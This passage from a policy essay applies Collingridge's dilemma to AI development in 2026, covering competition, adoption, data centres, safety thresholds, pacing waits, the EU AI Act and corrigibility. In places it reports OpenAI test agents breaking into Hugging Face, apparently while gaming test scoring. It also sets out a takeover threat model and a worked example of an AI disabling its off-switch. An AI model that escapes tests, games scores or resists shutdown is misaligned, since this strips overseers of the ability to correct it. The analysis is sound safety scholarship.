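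Both incidents happened during testing, before ordinary customers were involved. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds more generally that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. Collingridge expected serious harm to become visible only after a technology had spread. If an AI system can do damage before its release, people may learn of the danger while it is still easy to change course, which did not happen with the car. However, a government can no longer assume that delaying a release protects the public.

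### Who could have steered AI early

Collingridge wrote that a young technology is easy to control, but he did not say for whom. In AI's early years, developers decided what to train models on, what to release and who could use it. Governments had the legal authority to intervene, but little expertise and little evidence of harm to help them win support. AI was also less visible than cars were in 1908, when members of Parliament proposed mechanical speed limits. As late as September 2023, when the Census Bureau first put its questions about AI to businesses, only 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, according to Tabarrok. Before then, few people outside the industry had much reason to think about controlling AI, and fewer had the means to do it.

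If control means control by society, as it did for Collingridge, AI was probably never easy to control. While AI was still easy to change, the power to change it lay mostly with a small number of companies and researchers. The public could benefit from that power only if those companies chose to use it on the public's behalf.

The companies had less freedom than this suggests. Each could change its own model, but none could set the pace for the whole industry, because a company that slowed down risked losing customers and staff to the others.

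#### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to hold back progress, and that customers would get less for their subscriptions as a result.

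The plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. There is good reason to be suspicious of private agreements between rivals, because companies that promise one another to improve their products more slowly can save money at their customers' expense, and they could use safety as a respectable excuse.

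But competition discourages slowing down alone more than any other course. The plaintiffs themselves cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can legally slow down only separately unless the government permits something else.

That permission looked unlikely in September. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they might use the exemption to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to stay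 ahead of Chinese ones.

The dispute supports Collingridge's view that competition makes a technology harder to control, but it differs from his account in two ways. He was mainly worried that competitors would stop exploring alternatives, whereas the companies were worried about speed. He also expected the people who gain from a technology to defend it against control. Here the heads of four leading companies said they wanted some control, and still could not easily get it. (Saying so cost them very little, of course. The lawsuit contains only allegations, and public agreement with an essay does not show that any company slowed down.)

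Competition also affects the organisations that buy AI. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that these organisations adopt it before they have adequate safeguards because they fear falling behind. They compare this with the age of steam, when industrialists argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

### Young and entrenched at once

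AI is a general-purpose technology that people use for many unrelated tasks, as they use electricity, and it arrives in a series of models. It therefore does not go through a single progression from an early, flexible stage to a late, rigid one. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them and deciding to adopt those products, and argue that each happens at its own speed.

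A model can therefore be new and entrenched on the same day. Suppose a company supplies an automated customer service system to thousands of shops and replaces its model overnight. By morning, the shops depend on a model whose faults nobody has had time to discover. Conversely, a court might adopt a ten-year-old method for sorting documents that people understand well, without understanding as well how it will affect the court.

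*K*, the date when people know enough to act, and *L*, the date when control becomes slow and costly, therefore have to be worked out separately for each use of AI, which means hundreds of different dates. Whether it is too late to control AI depends on the use. There may be plenty of time to decide how schools should use it and very little left to decide how software companies should.

In the example of the shops, reliance on AI is more entrenched than the use of any particular model. The supplier can go back to the old model quite easily, but a shop that has dismissed its customer service staff cannot easily manage without any model. A rule that requires companies to change models may therefore stay easy to follow for years, while a rule that requires them to do without AI becomes steadily harder to follow. Collingridge's control horn applies much more strongly to the second kind of rule.

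### How much people depend on AI

Several surveys give a rough idea of how far this has gone. The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the results by firm size. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers American employees, as does the survey reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), which also estimates hours of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia.

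| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US business establishments that use AI, late 2026 | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| US firms with 250 or more employees that use AI, October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work every day, August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Share of US working hours spent using generative AI, May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
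| Time saved, as a share of US working hours, May 2026 | 2.2% | Nordqvist |
| Average use by executives in four countries | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |

These figures suggest that AI is spreading widely but that most people do not yet depend on it heavily. In a 40-hour week, 6.3 percent is about two and a half hours, and 2.2 percent is a little under an hour. If AI disappeared, the average American worker would need roughly an extra hour a week to do the same work. This would be annoying and expensive, but far less disruptive than losing cars would be. Yotzov and colleagues also found that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, although 69 percent of the firms were using it.

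Use is growing fairly quickly. In *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Kemp reports Gallup's finding that 13 percent of employees used AI daily in February 2026, three points fewer than in August. Among the largest American firms, the share using AI rose from around 30 percent to around 40 percent between February and October. Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", then about AI in any business function. Since October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked businesses about their use of "Super Intelligence".

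None of these surveys directly measures entrenchment, because people can use a technology without having adjusted much else to it. A translator may use AI for six hours a day and still be able to work without it. A bank may rely on an AI system that detects fraud by itself, so hardly any of its employees would count as using AI. If nobody at the bank could still do the checks, it would be far more dependent on AI than the translator. In February, 41 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices. This is closer to what Collingridge meant, but it doesn't show whether the organisations could return to their old practices. It would be more useful to ask businesses how long they could operate without AI and what that would cost them.

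The averages also hide large differences between industries. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing businesses use AI, according to Lichtenberg. In those industries, *L* may already have passed for some uses. It probably has not passed in much of the rest of the economy, so late 2026 is likely a better time than any later date to find out what people would need to do without AI.

### The scale of the data centres

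A company can change its software quickly, but the software runs in large data centres that are much harder to change. These data centres show at least some of Collingridge's four signs of inflexibility: long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure.

AI fits the dilemma's assumptions most clearly in its capital intensity. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. In the United States, yearly investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Companies spend much of this money before a building earns any revenue.

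The data centres also need special infrastructure, above all a large and steady supply of electricity. Torreggiani and colleagues note that the International Energy Agency projects data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. A power station or transmission line built for one of these sites may have few other customers nearby.

Lead time and unit size are less clear-cut. A large data-centre site takes longer to build than the few months that often separate one model from the next, so its owner has to order it before anyone knows which models will run there or how many people will want them. But the owner can usually finish and fill one building before starting another, so a half-finished site can do half the work, unlike a reactor, which produces no electricity until it is finished.

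The more important difference from a reactor is that a data centre can run many different models. If one model turns out to be dangerous, the owner can run a safer one on the same chips and lose little of the investment. The investment therefore makes it hard to reduce how much AI people use, but not nearly as hard to change which kind they use. An owner with large debts has a strong reason to oppose a rule that leaves the chips idle, but much less reason to oppose one that requires a better model.

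The boom could also become a hedging circle like the one in the electricity industry, in which companies build capacity to meet expected demand and the cheap spare capacity then creates that demand. Society could come to rely more on AI without anyone deciding that it should. The circle could still break if the demand doesn't appear, since the quarter of American businesses that use AI may not be enough paying customers to support a $1 trillion investment.

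Data centre construction also creates jobs, which would make it hard for a government to restrict the boom in a weak year for employment. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June. Total American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and one economist called the data centre boom the only remaining "bright spot". These jobs end when the buildings are finished, so this obstacle may be temporary, unlike the one created by the suburbs that grew up around the car.

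### Mistakes that allow no second try

All of Collingridge's advice assumes that people survive their mistakes and can still act on what they have learned. Leaded petrol harmed a great many children, but it left behind a society that could ban it. Some people think advanced AI could be different. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control of an AI much more capable than people would be fatal to everyone. The part of their argument that bears on Collingridge runs roughly as follows:

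1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will end up with.
2. A system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, could take control and prevent anyone from correcting it.
3. Before such a system exists, developers can try out their safety methods only on systems that are too weak to do this.
4. The methods therefore face their first real test when a failure is already impossible to undo.

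They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

Suppose that a new kind of system has a 20 percent chance of a serious failure, and that engineers halve that chance each time they study a failure. After three failures, the chance is down to 2.5 percent. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, through trial and error. But if the first failure kills everyone, only the initial 20 percent chance matters, however quickly people would have learned.

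The argument also adds a source of resistance to the control horn of the dilemma. In Collingridge's theory, change is resisted by what has built up around a technology, such as suburbs, refineries, debts and careers, whereas here the technology itself resists. An AI system could become impossible to control before any business depended on it, so low adoption would not show that it could still be controlled.

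Mistakes of this kind differ from mistakes that merely cannot be reversed. Torreggiani and colleagues mention an open-source AI hacking tool that exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions in October 2026. Nobody can make that data secret again, but the institutions can repair their systems, and others can learn from what happened. Trial and error is compatible with a good deal of permanent damage, as long as people can still do better next time.

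#### The case for gradual effects

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to correct their mistakes. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because turning methods into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are both slow. They reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable, and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, and expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work. They also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

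Surveys of use so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption well, with executives reporting that they use AI for 1.5 hours a week and see no effect on productivity. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so the break-in would have happened even if every other company had refused to use them. Their argument is therefore stronger for effects on jobs, schools and public services than for accidents inside the companies that build AI.

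They could reply that a system which escapes from a test still has to act in a world where people can switch off computers, freeze bank accounts and call the police. The incident gives this some support. People discovered what the agents had done, and METR concluded that the attack had probably grown out of attempts to game the test's scoring, rather than any plan to take over. The incident also produced a detailed record that developers can study. A system trying to take control would also have to succeed the first time, because people would learn from a failed attempt what to look for.

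Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that people stayed in control because the agents were not capable enough to prevent it. On their view, the incident is what one would expect before a much worse one. A UN scientific panel on AI similarly called the incident one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control.

The incident cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides could have predicted it. The most important question is whether remedies that work on weaker systems continue to work on stronger ones. If they do, developers can reduce the chance of failure before a failure would be fatal, and the 20 percent starting figure in the example above is far too high. If they do not, repeated success with earlier models provides very little evidence about a model whose failure would be fatal. Developers can collect some evidence by checking whether each remedy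 still works on the next model, but they would have to check before giving that model the chance to do serious harm.

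## Collingridge's remedy applied to decisions about AI

Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision leads to four questions about any decision on AI: how soon someone would notice a mistake, how much harm it would do in the meantime, how long it would take to correct, and how much the correction would cost. Croy was right that these questions cannot settle how much to pay for flexibility, but they can show which decisions would be easy to reverse, and for whom.

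### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that has trained a model can offer it as a hosted service, which means keeping the model on its own computers and letting customers use it over the internet. Or the company can release it as an open-weight model by publishing the weights. Suppose the model later proves very good at helping criminals break into hospital networks.

A company that hosts its model can look for suspicious use, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include software that screens for dangerous use and controls on which trusted customers are exempt from it. A company can rely on these protections only while it runs the model itself. If it has published the weights, it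 cannot see what people do with them, and an improved version will not replace the copies that criminals already have.

Suppose the break-ins cost hospitals £2 million a month. The company hosting the model notices after two months and stops them within days, having spent £3 million on monitoring and £1 million on the remedy, so the total loss is about £8 million. If the company had published the weights instead, it might have taken five months to notice. The break-ins would then continue until the hospitals had repaired their networks, which might take another year and cost £10 million. The hospitals would pay the full £44 million, although they had no say in the release.

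A hosted model stays this easy to correct only as long as nobody steals its weights, because a thief could turn it into an open-weight model. Anthropic once committed to a future security standard meant to stop even government hackers, but since February 2026 it has listed that standard only as a recommendation for the whole industry, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Hosting a model may therefore be less reversible than it looks if the most capable thieves target it.

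Hosting also moves some of the inflexibility to the customer. A hospital may spend a year testing one version of a hosted model, only for the company to replace it overnight. With an open-weight model, the hospital could keep using the version it had tested, even if the company raised its prices or closed. Collingridge wanted people to keep alternatives available, and open-weight models do this well.

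A company can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. A company that is unsure about the risks therefore has good reason to host the model first and look for faults. Researchers and small firms would have to wait for their own copies, though, and the delay would achieve little if a rival had already published a similar model.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

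Many AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and match them with safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. The capability thresholds in these frameworks are an attempt to agree beforehand on what would count as knowing enough to act. Anthropic's framework is a useful test of the idea because the company recently had to decide whether it had crossed one of its thresholds.

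The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a company's models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the pace, the gain would be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

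A significant acceleration is hard to notice in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify such an acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

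In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because such evidence arrives slowly, it is sensible to use expectations as well as measurements, but this means relying again on forecasts, which Collingridge distrusted. Zinner also points out that the public cannot check these forecasts, because Anthropic has withheld some of them to avoid helping competitors.

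The effect of crossing the threshold has changed too. Anthropic's earlier framework implied that the company would pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. The company dropped this in February 2026, arguing that less careful companies would take the lead if it paused alone. It also argued that attaching burdensome requirements to thresholds had given it a reason not to admit crossing them. Any scheme has this weakness if it relies on the people who would bear the burden of correcting a mistake to report it.

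Anthropic's policy now makes the admission easier to make. At this threshold, the company plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development, use AI to search them for security threats, and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures but says it cannot commit to them alone. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. Their view seems reasonable, although a threshold that a company can cross without stopping offers much less protection than the old one appeared to.

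The framework itself is very easy to correct. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Some flexibility is necessary because nobody knew in 2023 which tests would be important. But Anthropic can change the rules that restrain it, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it changed a definition because it learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient. Companies have less freedom to rewrite a law, which is one advantage of rules that change slowly.

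### A wait before a model helps build the next

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though people still direct the work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit to stop AI from eventually building its own successors without human understanding. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

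Collingridge's theory gives a good reason for such a wait. Suppose a model has written code for its successor and helped check the successor's safety. If the company then finds a fault in the first model, it has to examine the successor as well. If it finds the fault three generations later, it has four successors to examine. A model's successors can entrench a mistake much as suburbs entrenched the car. A wait gives people time to find a fault before another model depends on the faulty one.

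How long the wait should be depends partly on how quickly people discover serious faults. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had opened their first unauthorised channels about two months before the company noticed. A 90-day wait would probably have been long enough to discover this, but a 60-day wait might not have been. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would have been much too short. This is only one incident, however, and better monitoring could reveal such faults sooner.

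The proposal would slow AI down by less than the combined length of its waits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of models before people lose control, so 14-day waits would total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14-day waits by about two weeks. These are the middle values of very uncertain estimates.

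Even a short delay can do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, some patients will die because AI was slowed, though nobody will know which ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals.

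Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay was evidently useful, although the total doesn't show how serious the issues were. Lifland estimates that the delay alone will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

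Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Giving an agency power over the length of the wait partly answers this objection, but Amodei mentions only the power to lengthen it. Collingridge would have wanted an equally easy way to shorten it, such as an expiry date that forces legislators to review the evidence again.

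Amodei also wants US states to be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. States could then learn from one another's mistakes, as Lindblom might have hoped, but undoing a bad idea could require many separate repeals.

The deeper disagreement is whether a wait of this length is enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Collingridge's four questions cannot settle this, because they assume that people can survive a mistake and correct it.

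### The EU AI Act

The European Union has already had to correct its AI Act. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can show they comply by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard came out in October 2026.

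Legislators responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several dates:

| Provision | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| A regulatory sandbox in every member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

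EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval of the changes at the end of June 2026, about 14 months after the first missed deadline and five weeks before the first of the original start dates. The episode shows that legislators can change a detailed AI law before its main requirements take effect, but that this can be slow even when the problem is as easy to see as a missing document.

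Because of the postponement, firms that prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary and firms that did nothing benefited, so more firms may wait next time. Job applicants will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months, and employers may come to depend on AI hiring systems in the meantime. As passed in 2024, the Act also largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption's cutoff moves with the new dates, some systems released during the delay could stay outside the rules permanently.

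The sandboxes, where developers test systems under official supervision, should produce early evidence of mistakes. Under the original timetable, countries had to open them by the day the rules on hiring and similar uses began, which left no guaranteed time to learn from them. The new timetable leaves four months, which is still a short time to run a trial, understand the results and change anything.

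The 2024 Act also requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to evaluate the whole Act every few years. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can object. These provisions suit Collingridge's remedy well because officials can reconsider the rules without waiting for a scandal.

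But regular reviews do not guarantee that anyone will correct the substance of a rule. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and delayed this problem without fixing it. Someone who wants stronger rules could make much the same complaint, though they would want the Act changed in the opposite direction. Once companies have hired compliance staff and regulators have set up offices to enforce a law, changing its dates may be much easier than changing its basic design.

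### How the decisions compare

The table below applies the four questions to these decisions. Entries marked "J" are judgements. The others come from the sources or follow from how the decision works.

| Decision | How soon would someone notice a mistake? | What would it cost meanwhile? | How long would correction take? | What would correction cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host a model | Days to months (J) | Limited if the company can block misuse (J) | Hours to days, unless someone has stolen the weights (J) | Little for the company, more for customers who rely on one version (J) |
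| Publish the weights | Probably later, as the company cannot see their use (J) | Could continue for years (J) | The company cannot recall copies | Falls mostly on people exposed to the harm (J) |
| Set a threshold for automated research | Possibly only after progress has accelerated | Unknown, as research continues | Weeks or months to revise the policy | Little to revise it, but new safeguards may be expensive (J) |
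| Wait 60 to 90 days | Perhaps too late, as one serious fault took two months to find | Less than if a faulty model helped build its successor (J) | Quick if an agency can change the wait (J) | Slower progress, including in medicine (J) |
| Adopt the EU AI Act | Quickly for a missed deadline, slowly for a badly designed rule (J) | Wasted compliance or continued harm (J) | About 14 months to change the dates | High if firms and regulators have adapted to the law (J) |

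The answers about time are firmer than those about money, because people can check how long it took to amend a law but can only estimate the cost of a future mistake. Croy's objection therefore still applies.

### AI that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how to build AI that is corrigible in the sense alignment researchers use. This is difficult because a system pursuing a goal may have reasons to resist correction.

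An AI system could have a reason to resist being switched off even without anything like fear. Suppose a company builds a system whose only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. The system estimates that it will deliver 1,000 if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that staff will switch it off before it starts. It would therefore deliver 900 on average if it left the switch alone, compared with 980 if it spent a little time disabling the switch. Disabling the switch is the better plan for meeting its goal. The system would also resist if staff tried to give it a different goal, because it would then deliver fewer parcels.

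One remedy is to reward the system for being switched off. If the reward is worth 100 parcels, leaving the switch alone is worth 910 and the system will still disable it. If the reward is worth 2,000, the system will do better by provoking the staff into switching it off. If the reward is worth exactly 1,000, the system has no reason to prevent or encourage use of the switch. Soares and colleagues discuss this approach, called utility indifference, and find it insufficient, partly because a system that is indifferent to the switch has no reason to give one to any new system it builds.

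"Corrigibility" lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it should not deceive or manipulate the people in charge. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or creates other systems. None of the proposals examined in the paper met all four requirements. The argument for corrigibility applies less directly to today's language models because they do not have a single goal written into them, but their developers face the related problem of not knowing exactly what goals training has produced.

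Anthropic tries to address this through the character of its Claude models. Under the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Claude should generally put safety ahead of its other values when they conflict, which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude can disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or try to escape being retrained or shut down.

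Anthropic's constitution asks models not to resist oversight because training is imperfect, and a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. This resembles Collingridge's argument from fallibility, but concerns a model's values rather than a government's decision. Anthropic accepts that such a model will not resist even when resisting would have been right, but considers this better than relying on a model whose values nobody can yet verify.

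A written constitution is not evidence that a model will follow it. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to search for training that departs from the constitution and to assess how Claude behaves. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

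### How the two meanings connect

"Corrigible" is an ordinary English adjective for something that people can correct, and alignment researchers could easily have chosen it independently of Collingridge. The shared word therefore does not show that they took the idea from him.

An AI system that resists correction makes the decision to use it less corrigible. A company that hosts a faulty model normally expects to replace it within days. If the model hides the fault, the company will notice later and suffer more damage in the meantime. If the model has also interfered with the monitoring or copied itself elsewhere, correction will take longer and cost more, so the answers to all four of Collingridge's questions get worse.

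Anthropic's policy describes part of this problem, the risk that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. It also notes that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it. This makes Collingridge's first question especially important for AI, since people may still be able to undo sabotage if they find it soon enough.

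A decision to use an AI system that resists correction can still be corrigible. For example, a researcher might safely study such a system if it has no access to anything important and nobody depends on it. A decision to use a corrigible system can also become hard to reverse, because people can come to depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.

Open-weight models create a more awkward conflict between the two meanings. If anyone can retrain a model, criminals can too, including to remove its safeguards. Making such a model easier to change may make it harder for its developer to correct the decision to publish it.
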